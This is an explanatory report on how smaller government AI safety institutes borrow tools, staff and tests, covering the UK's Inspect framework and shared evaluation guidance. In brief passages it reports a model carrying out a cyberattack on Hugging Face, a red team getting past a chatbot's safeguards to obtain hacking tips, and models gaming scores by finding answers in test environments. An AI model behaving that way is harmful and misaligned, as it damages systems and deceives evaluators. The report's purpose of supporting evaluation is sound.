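# How smaller AI safety institutes rely on shared tools, joint testing and borrowed staff

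## What is an AI safety institute, and how small are the smaller ones?

An AI safety institute is a government body, or one with a government mandate, that evaluates advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies. The British institute has more than a hundred technical staff, while the other institutes operating in 2024 had some 20 to 30 people each. Two governments joined the network before saying whether they would set up an institute. Members with few staff have relied on those with more for testing software, joint tests of AI models and secondments, which are temporary postings of staff to another organisation.

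AI safety institutes go by different names. Britain has an AI Security Institute, the United States a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute) and France a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the think tank IAPS compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their main work was evaluation, supported by research, writing standards and cooperating with industry and other governments. IAPS also reported criticisms of the model, including that the institutes overlap with existing standards bodies and that their close relationships with AI companies, though productive, may make them less impartial.

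The EU's member, the AI Office, fits this description badly because it enforces the EU AI Act. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), the Centre for Future Generations denied that the Office is an AI safety institute and noted that, more than 104 days after the launch, it still had no chief scientist or head for its safety unit.

### From two institutes to a network of ten

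The British and American governments announced their institutes at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network to connect the institutes. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement of Intent, committed the signatories to very little. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), found that the statement contained no specific goals or mechanisms and only listed things that cooperation "may include", such as shared resources and jointly developed evaluations.

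The Network's membership changed before its first meeting. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul, so *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counted ten countries and the EU. In September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place, and Germany and Italy were no longer on the list. The members were then Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their technical experts met in San Francisco that November.

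Members did not need an institute to join the Network. Just before the San Francisco meeting, neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would establish one. CSIS suggested that the Network could ask later applicants to show minimum expertise and capacity before joining, since each member without them would make it harder to work together.

In December 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to a UK government press release. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when they met again in Seoul and finished their first joint guidance, as the AI Security Institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

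### What one serious evaluation needs

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. The Network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), describes the steps in order. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a new model would help someone break into computer systems. The evaluators first write down that question and the exact ability they mean to measure. They then choose a set of tasks. If the tasks are so easy that all strong models pass, the scores won't distinguish between those models, and if the tasks were in the model's training data, its score will overstate its ability. Next, they fix a protocol, which covers the wording of the prompts, the model's settings, the number of attempts at each task and the rules for scoring. They then work on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance, for instance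 by rewording prompts that it refuses or misreads. After these steps, they write the code, run the test and look for errors.

Scoring is simple for multiple-choice questions but harder for everything else. When many different answers could be right, evaluators often use a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output, usually against a written list of criteria. Judge models make mistakes, so people also grade a sample of the outputs, which is called annotation, and compare their grades with the judge model's. The Network treats this comparison as one of the most important steps in moving from human to automatic grading. It also warns that once evaluators decide to automate, they drift towards testing whatever a machine can easily score, which may not be what the ministry asked about.

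An agent is an AI system that plans and uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The Network left agents out of its first guidance because testing them raises extra questions about how reliably they perform from one run to the next, what software to build around the model, and how to set up the closed environment in which they act.

A serious evaluation of an advanced model needs people who can write and run it, software, computing power, a sandbox, access to the model, knowledge of the threat, and someone who will act on the result.

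Governments struggle to hire experts in AI testing. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that they could easily earn more in private companies. He hoped to recruit them for "tours of duty", as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The British institute opened an office in San Francisco partly to be near the people it wanted to hire. Most governments cannot open an office there, and *AI Safety Institutes* proposed secondments and shared tools as a remedy, above all for developing countries.

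Software is the easiest input for a new institute to get. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are toolkits for running evaluations, and both include many public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), so a new institute doesn't have to write its own.

In July 2026 the British institute warned that evaluators who spend little on computing may underestimate how capable a model is at cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A low-budget test may be less precise, and it is also more likely to make a model look safer than it is. The Network's guidance leaves open whether less compute-intensive versions of an evaluation count as good practice, which matters to any institute that can afford only those versions.

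A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a tested model can run code without reaching outside systems. Building a secure one is hard even for rich companies. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were also involved in security incidents during testing. An institute with a handful of engineers has good reason both to adopt a sandbox that others have already tried and to check it.

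An institute can test an open-weight model without permission, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run its trained parameters. With other models, the developer decides how much access to give. It may let evaluators send prompts and read the answers, or let them examine the model's internal workings, and it may provide the version from before or after the final round of training. *AI Safety Institutes* called these distinctions pivotal and said that prompts and answers alone would probably not be enough for a thorough evaluation. The EU AI Office has legal guarantees of access, while other institutes have mostly had to rely on voluntary commitments.

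Knowledge of the threat is even harder to get from outside. A test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon is only as good as its designers' understanding of how people make such weapons, and much of that knowledge is secret. Some tests may be open only to government bodies authorised to handle sensitive information. Even friendly partners have reasons to withhold material. In a piece written for the Network, the Canadian institute argued for as much transparency as possible about evaluations, except for datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The Network recommends keeping test questions or answers private, to reduce the risk that models train on them. An institute can therefore download the testing software for free but still lack useful questions to run with it.

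Finally, the result has to reach someone willing and able to act on it. In the spring of 2026, the British institute's red team, the staff who simulate attacks, needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team tells the company about such findings and the company tries to fix the fault. The team cannot order a repair. For institutes short of time, computing power, access and expertise, INESIA advises settling beforehand which decision the test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. It then recommends a light test to see whether anything is worth pursuing.

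### Staff, money and host bodies

In autumn 2024, CSIS estimated that the more established institutes each had roughly 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical experts, and that a typical annual budget was around $10 million. Britain's budget was an exception, at about £50 million ($65 million) a year.

The gap has since widened because the British institute has grown. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute's website gives the same staff figure and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, without a number. Its total staff must therefore be higher than the "roughly 100 employees" that The Star reported in May 2026, a figure that probably covers only technical staff.

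Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* (2026) put the British institute's budget at about £66 million a year and noted that the government had given the institute £240 million in 2025. At that rate the £240 million would last more than three and a half years, so it presumably covers several years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million.

CAISI, the American centre, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. That is less than an eighth of the British budget at the exchange rate CSIS used. The centre also has no law of its own. A bill before Congress in July 2026 would give it one, along with $20 million a year, though the sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

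Funding for the others is hard to compare because governments have announced different kinds of sums. The Centre for Future Generations says Canada's C$50 million covers five years, which makes it C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million, but CSIS found no period specified. Singapore's S$50 million was a 2022 grant to set up the Digital Trust Centre, which later became its institute, and it was unknown how much of the grant remained by 2024. The EU's €46.5 million was for setting up the whole AI Office, including its regulators, and came out of existing budgets.

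Host bodies also change. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July that the British institute would move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. Australia was undecided in 2024 but had an institute by February 2026, when DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) described it as part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

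The table gives the source and date of each entry. A blank cell does not mean that the government has published no figure or that its institute has no staff or money.

| Member | Staff | Budget | Host body | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | | | Department of Industry, Science and Resources; DSIT, February 2026 | Part of a government department; DSIT, February 2026 |
| Canada | | C$50m over five years from 2024; Centre for Future Generations, 2024 | | |
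| European Union | About 50 expected in the AI safety unit; CSIS, 2024 | €46.5m to set up the whole AI Office; Centre for Future Generations, 2024 | European Commission (DG Connect); Centre for Future Generations, 2024 | Regulator under the EU AI Act; Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
| France | | | Inria (computer science) and LNE (metrology), before INESIA took its name; Centre for Future Generations, 2024 | |
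| Japan | | | Information-technology Promotion Agency; CSIS, 2024 | Government body without regulatory powers; IAPS, 2024 |
| Kenya | | | | |
| South Korea | | | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute; CSIS, 2024 | Inside a government-funded research organisation; CSIS, 2024 |
| Singapore | | S$50m set-up grant of 2022; Centre for Future Generations, 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University; CSIS, 2024 | Inside a government-funded research organisation; CSIS, 2024 |
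| United Kingdom | Over 100 technical, others uncounted; DSIT, 2025–26 | About £66m a year; Mint, September 2026 | Cabinet Office, previously DSIT; Cabinet Office, July 2026 | Government body without regulatory powers; IAPS, 2024 |
| United States | | $10m for fiscal 2026; FedScoop, July 2026 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce; CSIS, 2024 | No statute of its own, bill pending; FedScoop, July 2026 |

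### Which members count as smaller

A smaller institute here means a Network member with far fewer technical staff than the British institute. The term covers Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The grouping is based on the 2024 CSIS range, and several of the seven were also still hiring or had no institute at the time. This evidence is old, but an institute with 30 staff in 2024 would have had to more than triple in size to match Britain's technical staff alone.

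The United States is not among the seven, although its budget would put it there, because it supplies more to other institutes than it borrows. Its institute is part of NIST, and the Network's guidance on evaluations is based mainly on NIST's. By 2024 its director said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. The EU AI Office is also a special case. Its safety unit is expected to have 50 people, at most half the British technical staff, but the Office can request information from developers and penalise them, which changes what it needs from a partner. Singapore's institute has few staff but supplies its own toolkit, so it is both a supplier and a borrower.

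Headcount is a crude measure of size, because an institute inside a university or a national laboratory can use researchers, computers and administrators that the host pays for and the institute's own headcount leaves out. South Korea's institute is in a large electronics laboratory, and France's grew out of a partnership between a computer science institute and the national metrology laboratory. It is unclear whose staff to count for Singapore's, since CSIS places it in a university, while the Centre for Future Generations lists its parent organisations as a government agency for communications and media and a foundation for AI testing. Counting only the people contracted to the institute itself would make all three look weaker than they are. Counting everyone in the host organisation would overstate their size by much more, since most of those people work on something else.

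## How can borrowed capacity be told from capability of one's own?

Two institutes with the same number of staff can differ greatly in what they could do alone. Borrowed capacity is work that an institute can do only because a partner supplies the tool, test design, staff or model access. An institute's own capability is work that it can choose, carry out, check and repeat without that partner. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both result in a finished evaluation with the institute's name on it.

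### The case for borrowing

Ten institutes that each write their own program to run tests and record scores pay roughly ten times what they would pay to share one. CSIS argued in 2024 that the Network could bring such economies of scale. Until then the institutes had cooperated in pairs, and by pooling resources and expertise they could stop duplicating one another's research.

CSIS also suggested that members might divide the work by comparative advantage, with each doing the work for which it gives up the least, even if another member is better at everything. Suppose British testers could write both a cyberattack test and a Swahili-language test faster than a Kenyan team could, but their lead is much larger in cyberattacks. Both sides gain if the Kenyans write the Swahili test, because the British can then spend that time on cyberattacks, where they are most useful.

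The Network's members shared responsibilities equally by default. CSIS feared that if every member led a project, the Network would lose time and focus, and some institutes would have to contribute before they were ready. It proposed that more mature institutes, such as those of the US, the UK and Singapore, take on more responsibility, while members like Kenya and Australia contribute in specialised ways. In 2024 it thought it was too early to fix these roles, and said they could shift as institutes matured.

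A division of labour needs members who can contribute, and the minimum level of expertise that CSIS proposed for applicants would help to ensure this. Governments that fell short could work with the Network through bodies such as the OECD or the G20. CSIS saw a drawback in excluding them, because developing countries might notice risks that the current members had missed. The requirement would also prevent governments from using membership to acquire the expertise they lack. CSIS wanted members' influence in the Network to match their contributions, which would leave those that borrow the most with the least influence over the tests they borrow.

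### Structure without the work

Organisations often adopt a structure because others expect it of them. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, programmes and stated goals) from its daily work. They argued that some structures come to be seen as the proper, modern way of doing things. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures help with the work. For example, a firm may commission econometric analyses that nobody reads or believes because they reassure its investors.

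General rules don't fit every particular case. If the organisation drops its formal structure, it loses legitimacy, and if it enforces the structure strictly, the poor fit becomes obvious. So it keeps the structure but lets the work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Goals become vague, managers stop looking closely at what staff do, and the organisation counts activities instead of results: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies accept credentials at face value because that is more comfortable than inspecting the work.

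Decoupling is most likely where outsiders cannot easily judge the output, and Meyer and Rowan named research units and government bureaucracies among their examples. An AI safety institute is usually both, and few people outside the field can tell a good evaluation from a poor one. Decoupling is therefore plausible there, but Meyer and Rowan offered propositions for others to test, illustrated mainly with American schools, hospitals and firms. They also took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. People who have publicly committed themselves to a structure may work hard to make it succeed, so an institute that starts with little capability could still develop it. Institutes may also imitate others in good faith. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in a highly structured field often end up alike because each is trying to deal rationally with uncertainty.

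Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, applied the idea to governments that receive development aid. They used the term isomorphic mimicry for organisations that hide their inability to do the work by copying the outward forms of capable ones. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse and jail. The courthouse was used twice in its first year while a backlog of 800 cases grew. Mozambique passed new public finance laws and installed an advanced information system. It averaged a B for its formal rules and a C for carrying them out on a scorecard designed by donors, and ministry officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

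Pritchett and colleagues say donors encourage this when they measure success by the inputs they provide or the training sessions they hold. Even good training may change nothing if the organisation is attempting far more than it can manage, a condition they call premature load bearing. In a later book, *Building State Capability* (2017), Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock list IT systems that governments introduce and never use among the symptoms. They recommend that officials start from a problem they face and adapt solutions to it step by step.

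Most of this evidence comes from countries with weak administrations, and the three authors chose their cases because they knew them well. The smaller AI safety institutes mostly belong to rich states with competent civil services. Pritchett and colleagues even used Singapore as their yardstick for a highly capable state. They accept that copying is right where a problem has a single technical answer, as with a vaccine, but object to it where the work depends heavily on local judgement. An evaluation involves both kinds of work. The program that sends prompts to a model and records its answers can be the same in Nairobi and Ottawa, but someone in each capital still has to decide which risks to test for and how bad a score must be before a minister should act.

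### Why using outside knowledge takes skill

An institute can also fail to benefit from a borrowed tool that it wants to use. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, studied why some firms profit from outside research and others don't. They defined absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it, and argued that it depends largely on what the organisation already knows. They drew partly on the psychology of learning. For instance, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students with no programming experience, because they better understood what the commands were for.

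Cohen and Levinthal thought that hiring people with a missing skill works only up to a point, because much of what makes an expert useful is familiarity with the organisation's own problems and routines, which newcomers pick up slowly. They also warned against relying on one or two "gatekeepers", who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, because the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. A small institute runs this risk if it sends the same engineer to every Network meeting or leaves all its testing to a secondee.

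An organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field may miss developments that would have persuaded it to start again, and the longer it waits, the more it has to learn. Cohen and Levinthal called this lockout. They also argued that organisations taking part in joint research must each invest in their own in-house ability to use the results, on top of what they contribute to the venture.

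Their statistical test covered 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms in the mid-1970s. They reasoned that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because it is less tailored to a firm's needs. If firms do research partly to learn, they should therefore spend more on it where basic science matters more, and the firms in the sample did. In one version of the analysis, each extra point of relevance that managers gave a basic science, on a seven-point scale, was associated with research spending that was higher by 0.19 per cent of sales. Each extra point for an applied science was associated with spending that was lower by 0.08 per cent of sales. Computer science was an exception, an applied field that looked more like a basic one, perhaps because it was advancing so quickly that firms needed more research of their own to keep up.

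That exception bears on AI testing, which changes at least as fast. Still, the data cover spending by profit-seeking firms, not public bodies, and Cohen and Levinthal could not measure absorptive capacity directly. Their argument also has a limit that favours borrowers. Where people can use outside knowledge without special expertise, doing their own research adds nothing to their ability to absorb it, and an innovation built entirely into equipment spreads faster than one that demands skill from its users. An evaluation tool that anyone could run correctly would therefore take little absorptive capacity to use, though judging whether its score means anything would take more.

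### When one more input changes nothing

Take an invented institute. Its staff have time for four evaluations a year, its software could handle twenty, and developers give it access to two models, each of which it tests once. If every evaluation needs all three inputs, yearly output is the smallest of the three figures:

output = min(staff, software, access) = min(4, 20, 2) = 2.

A partner now donates software that could handle forty evaluations a year, but output stays at two. The table shows how other kinds of help would affect output, with each input given as the number of evaluations it allows in a year.

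| Change | Staff | Software | Access | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 4 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Better software | 4 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| A secondee joins | 6 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Access to ten models | 4 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Access to ten models, and software that halves staff time | 8 | 20 | 10 | 8 |

A press release could truthfully describe either the software or the secondee as a contribution, but neither produces another evaluation until access to models improves. Once the institute can test ten models, staff time becomes the limit, and a secondee would raise output from four evaluations to six.

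In the last row, the assumption that inputs cannot replace one another no longer holds. If ready-made tests and automatic scoring cut the work on each evaluation from fifty staff days to twenty-five, the same people can do eight evaluations instead of four. Better software then replaces some staff time, which raises output if staff time was the limit. If the institute had access to only two models, the software would save time but output would still be two.

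The institute could also partly make up for lacking access to closed models by using spare staff time to test open-weight ones, which it can do without permission. Two more of these tests would be useful if the government wants to know about models that anyone can download, but they would reveal little about a closed model that its hospitals are about to use.

The formula counts evaluations without measuring their quality, and it treats each input as fixed. In practice, staff who run two evaluations learn from them and may manage five the next year, while staff who don't understand a borrowed tool can't help use it. The total also doesn't show who supplied the inputs. An institute that reports eight evaluations may have done all the work itself or only added its name to a partner's work.

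### Four checks

The definition of own capability suggests four questions to ask about a piece of work:

1. Would the work continue if the partner withdrew?
2. Can the institute alter the tool or the test?
3. Can it find a mistake in the partner's result?
4. Can it answer a question that its own government asks?

It makes sense to assess an institute's own capability one task at a time, since it may write excellent tests in its own language but depend on a partner for everything to do with cyberattacks. A specialised institute will lack some capabilities by design, which may be a sensible choice if its partners are reliable.

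The best evidence that an institute can work without its partner is an evaluation it repeated after the partner left. Weaker evidence includes trained staff on its own payroll, its own copy of the code, and contracts for computing and model access in its own name. Pritchett and colleagues describe a similar test for small-scale development projects, which are meant to keep functioning after outside support ends. Open-source software makes this test look easier to pass than it is, because a downloaded copy will run the day after its maintainers quit but may fail a year later when developers change how their models connect to it. Survival is also a poor sign of quality, because an organisation that nobody inspects can carry on for years without doing useful work. Even the largest institutes would have to stop some of their work if companies withdrew model access, so failing this test doesn't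 by itself distinguish a smaller institute from a larger one.

Evidence that an institute can alter a tool includes code that the tool's maintainers have accepted, new test tasks, or a changed scoring rule with published reasons. Small changes are weaker evidence. Translating prompts, for example, takes skill in the language but may not require understanding how the test works. A contractor may also have written the code. A lack of visible changes proves little, because the institute may keep its changes private, find that the tool already suits it, or leave a test alone so that its scores remain comparable with everyone else's.

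Finding a partner's mistake comes closest to absorptive capacity, since it requires judging outside knowledge as well as using it. Good evidence would be a repeat of the partner's test that gave a different result, with an explanation the partner accepted. A different score alone is weak evidence, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Matching scores are also weak evidence if both institutes used the same faulty software. Institutes that depend on a partner's goodwill may raise errors privately or overlook them, so the published record probably understates how many they find. Partners could avoid this problem by planting a few known errors in a set of results and counting how many the borrower catches.

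The evidence for the last question is a series of dated documents that record a ministry's request, a test the institute designed or chose to meet it, an answer, and a decision that used the answer. Much of this record may be secret. A ministry that knows its institute's limits may also ask only what the institute can already answer, which makes a weak institute look responsive. A capable institute can also have nothing to show because no minister has asked it anything. Sometimes the right answer is a partner's report, read critically and applied to local conditions. An institute that supplies such an answer has shown its own judgement even though it ran no test, and the government may need nothing more until it asks about a risk that no partner has studied.

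## What does the Inspect framework supply, and which institutes use it?

Inspect is a free software library for writing and running evaluations of language models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released it on 10 May 2024, shortly before governments agreed at the Seoul summit to form the Network. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) that he hoped Inspect could be "a building block for AI Safety Institutes" and for other researchers.

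J.J. Allaire, who led Inspect's development, previously worked on RStudio and Quarto, two popular open-source programs for data analysis and publishing. He argued in *UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect Testing Platform* that open code would bring in outside improvements and let independent researchers check the methods, which might reassure policymakers who distrusted AI. According to hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, a set of notes on one of Allaire's talks, the British institute runs nearly all its automated evaluations on Inspect, the same software that other governments can download.

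### How an evaluation runs

In UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation, every evaluation has a dataset, a solver and a scorer, which the user joins in a short Python program. The dataset is usually a table with a prompt in one column and either the right answer or grading instructions in the next. The solver gets an answer to each prompt. In the simplest case it sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply, but it can also ask the model to reason step by step, have it criticise its own answer, or carry on a longer conversation. The scorer grades the answer by matching text, comparing multiple-choice letters or asking a judge model.

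Evaluating an agent also requires tools and a sandbox. UK AISI's *Tutorial* takes an example from hacking contests, in which the model must find a secret string of text on a Linux machine. The solver is an agent that repeatedly reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the result until it submits an answer. The tools are Python functions that let the model run commands, write code or search the web, and users can add their own. Because the model chooses which commands to run, Inspect confines it to a Docker container, a common type of sandbox. The user sets limits on messages, time, computing or cost so that a stuck agent doesn't run up a large bill. In the tutorial's example, the model gets three attempts and thirty messages, and the scorer checks whether its answer contains the secret string.

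Inspect writes each run to a log, which the user can read in a browser or turn into tables for statistical analysis. A large batch of tests that is interrupted can resume where it stopped. A companion program uses a language model to search the logs for problems such as refusals, or signs that the tested model detected the test. The user can repeat a test on another company's model, or on an open-weight model running on the institute's own computers, by changing the model's name in the command. Inspect mainly saves an institute this routine engineering, which has little to do with any particular risk.

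### Ten fraud prompts in Kiswahili

Suppose a Kenyan ministry wants to test, with ten prompts, whether popular chatbots will help people write mobile-money scams in Kiswahili. Its evaluators first look for an existing test in UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*. The catalogue includes a test of whether agents will take part in fraud, and another in which a "con-artist" model tries to talk a second model into donating money. It also has maths problems in ten languages and questions about Ugandan culture, but no description mentions fraud in Kiswahili. Scams that work in one country may make no sense in another, so the evaluators write their own prompts instead of translating an existing set. One asks for a text message claiming that the recipient was sent money by mistake and must return it.

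Next to each prompt, the evaluators write down what counts as helping a fraudster. This is hard to define because a chatbot might refuse but then explain how such scams usually work, write the message in English, or write one too clumsy to fool anyone. The evaluators have to decide which of these responses count as help, and Inspect then applies their rule.

The program is short. It loads the table, sends each prompt to the chatbot and passes the reply to a judge model. Unless the user names another judge, the tested model grades its own answers. A chatbot that writes a scam message because it fails to recognise it as a scam may well make the same mistake when grading. The evaluators therefore pick a different model as judge, and it has to read Kiswahili well.

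Because answers vary from run to run, the evaluators try each prompt five times on each of three chatbots. That takes 150 calls to the chatbots and another 150 to the judge. Inspect sends several calls at a time and records the results. The institute needs an account with each company and pays for all 300 calls, which should cost little for short messages.

People who speak Kiswahili then have to check the judge. If the judge marks 12 of one chatbot's 50 answers as helpful to a fraudster, and human graders mark those 12 plus 6 more, the judge has missed a third of the harmful answers. The evaluators can rewrite the grading criteria, try another judge or grade everything by hand, which is feasible with 150 answers but not with 15,000.

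The small number of prompts also limits what the test can show. If a chatbot helps with three of the ten prompts in a single run, Inspect can report a rate of 30 per cent with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Even if the ten prompts were a random sample of such requests, the true rate could plausibly lie between 11 and 60 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval by Wilson's method). If the chatbot helped with 30 of 100 prompts, the range would narrow to between 22 and 40 per cent. Running the same ten prompts five times shows how much the answers vary, but it doesn't test scams that the prompts leave out.

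The ministry may also ask whether an agent would carry out a scam as well as write one. Inspect supplies the agent loop, the container and the limits. The evaluators must write a fake address book, a messaging tool that stores texts without sending them, and a scorer that checks the stored texts. For both tests, the institute has to know how fraud works in Kenya, and the ministry has to decide whether 30 per cent is bad enough to act on.

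### Ready-made tests and the people who maintain them

For the many questions less local than this one, an institute can often use an existing test. In November 2024, UK AISI launched Inspect Evals, a free collection of tests, with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been keeping their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left little chance for peer review. Tests of agents had been especially slow to set up, but with the collection a user could start one with a single command.

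The collection grew from dozens of tests at launch to more than 70 about eight months later, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), and to more than 200 by June 2026. Most of them run on an ordinary computer. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends 100 gigabytes of free disk space for the whole collection and says most tests need only half a gigabyte of free memory, though some agent tests need up to 32 gigabytes.

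The tests take more work to maintain than to download. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, says the organisation maintained the collection of tests under contract to UK AISI. Arcadia Impact had asked to double its capacity from 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but because of budget limits and a new tax charge, it got £53,000 for three months, enough for 1.2. It estimated that engineers would need at least 68 hours, apparently per week, to handle most bug reports and proposed changes on time, and it expected to have fewer than 45. Private grant-makers gave it another $50,000 to cover the gap.

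Many of the tests began as code for research papers, whose authors had little reason to make them robust enough for governments to use before a model's release. Six staff members at UK AISI and two at CAISI, the American centre, sent the maintainers detailed feedback. Users complained that some tests crashed and others failed without warning, so they had to do their own checks. A change in other software could also break a test or alter its behaviour unnoticed. Some tests stopped working when Hugging Face moved to version 4.0.0 of its software.

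If users at the British and American institutes have to check these tests, a smaller institute can't safely skip that step, and it has fewer people to do it. It can share what it finds, but the London nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains the collection and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it, or publish a test themselves and add it to a public register. An institute that tests for something sensitive may be unwilling to upload its logs. It can still repair its own copy, but other users won't get the repair, and the institute may have to redo it after each update.

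### A manual for building an institute's computer systems

Inspect runs on top of other infrastructure, most of which UK AISI had to build for itself. On 18 June 2026 the institute published a guide to this infrastructure, the Engineering Playbook, along with some of the code. It wrote in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that each team attempting serious evaluation builds such systems from scratch and rarely documents them. It offered the guide to individual researchers and to organisations "building their own AISI". The playbook has five layers, and an institute can adopt any of them separately. The last column of the table shows what an institute using the playbook would still have to find.

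| Layer | What the playbook covers | What the institute must still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | The testing framework, for repeatable tests that work across companies' models | Questions, grading rules and people to check the grades |
| Isolate | Ways to contain a tested model, with stricter containment for riskier work | Machines, and a judgement of how risky the work is |
| Connect | A link between researchers and model companies that records calls and controls spending | Accounts, access permissions and money for the calls |
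| Run | A researcher's working platform, including data and computing | A computing budget and engineers to run the platform |
| Scale | Hosting the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer | Time on a supercomputer |

The playbook is most useful to an institute that already has engineers, because it saves them from repeating British mistakes. It links to code only where open code exists, so the engineers would have to build some parts from a description. The Scale layer is the hardest to copy, because the AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

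A platform also needs constant attention once it works. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute described how its engineers had used advanced AI models to look for faulty settings in their research platform. An institute that copied the design would have to do similar checks, since it could make mistakes in setting up its own cloud accounts.

### Shared written guidance

British staff showed the playbook to the other members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in Seoul in July 2026, at the meeting where the Network completed its joint guidance on automated evaluation. The guidance contains similar practical advice, such as how evaluators can avoid fooling themselves when they adjust a test. Evaluators often reword prompts until a model performs well, but wording fitted to particular questions may not work on others. The Network therefore suggests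 dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for adjustments, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent kept unseen for the final score.

With 100 questions, that could mean 4 for exploring, 72 for adjusting and 24 for the final test. With the ten Kiswahili prompts, it would mean roughly 2, 6 and 2, so a chatbot's final score from one run could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The Network calls the percentages used for this split a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each set matters more than the set's share of the total. The Kenyan evaluators would have to write many more prompts before they could safely adjust any of them.

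Other advice covers mistakes newcomers might not think of. Companies that host the same model may run it with different settings, which can change its capabilities, so evaluators should record which provider they used and compare some early results with the developer's published scores. They should keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge. They should also read some of the transcripts, because models sometimes get high scores by finding the answers online or in files left in the test environment.

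The larger partners' work is prominent in the guidance, which follows an American draft, refers readers to British advice on drawing out a model's best performance, and cites a Singaporean handbook on testing applications. CAISI (2026) reported that the consensus emerging from the Network's December 2025 meeting reflected many of the centre's efforts, and that it would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network. The advice may still be sound, and much of it would apply in any country, but the larger partners' influence gives smaller members a reason to take part in writing the next version.

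Some smaller institutes contributed to the main guidance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says that Australia contributed through its AI safety institute, but not which parts it worked on. Members also wrote companion articles. The Canadian article, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, lists others by France, Singapore and the EU AI Office. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, Singapore's article deals with testing a complete AI system in realistic conditions, which the main guidance hardly covers. An institute with few staff can contribute written knowledge because a good idea doesn't require a large team.

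The guidance is meant for evaluators who use existing tests, and it should help a new institute run them more reliably. It leaves out how to build new evaluations and how to interpret results, which a government would need to know if no existing test covered its question.

### Which governments use it, and who writes the code

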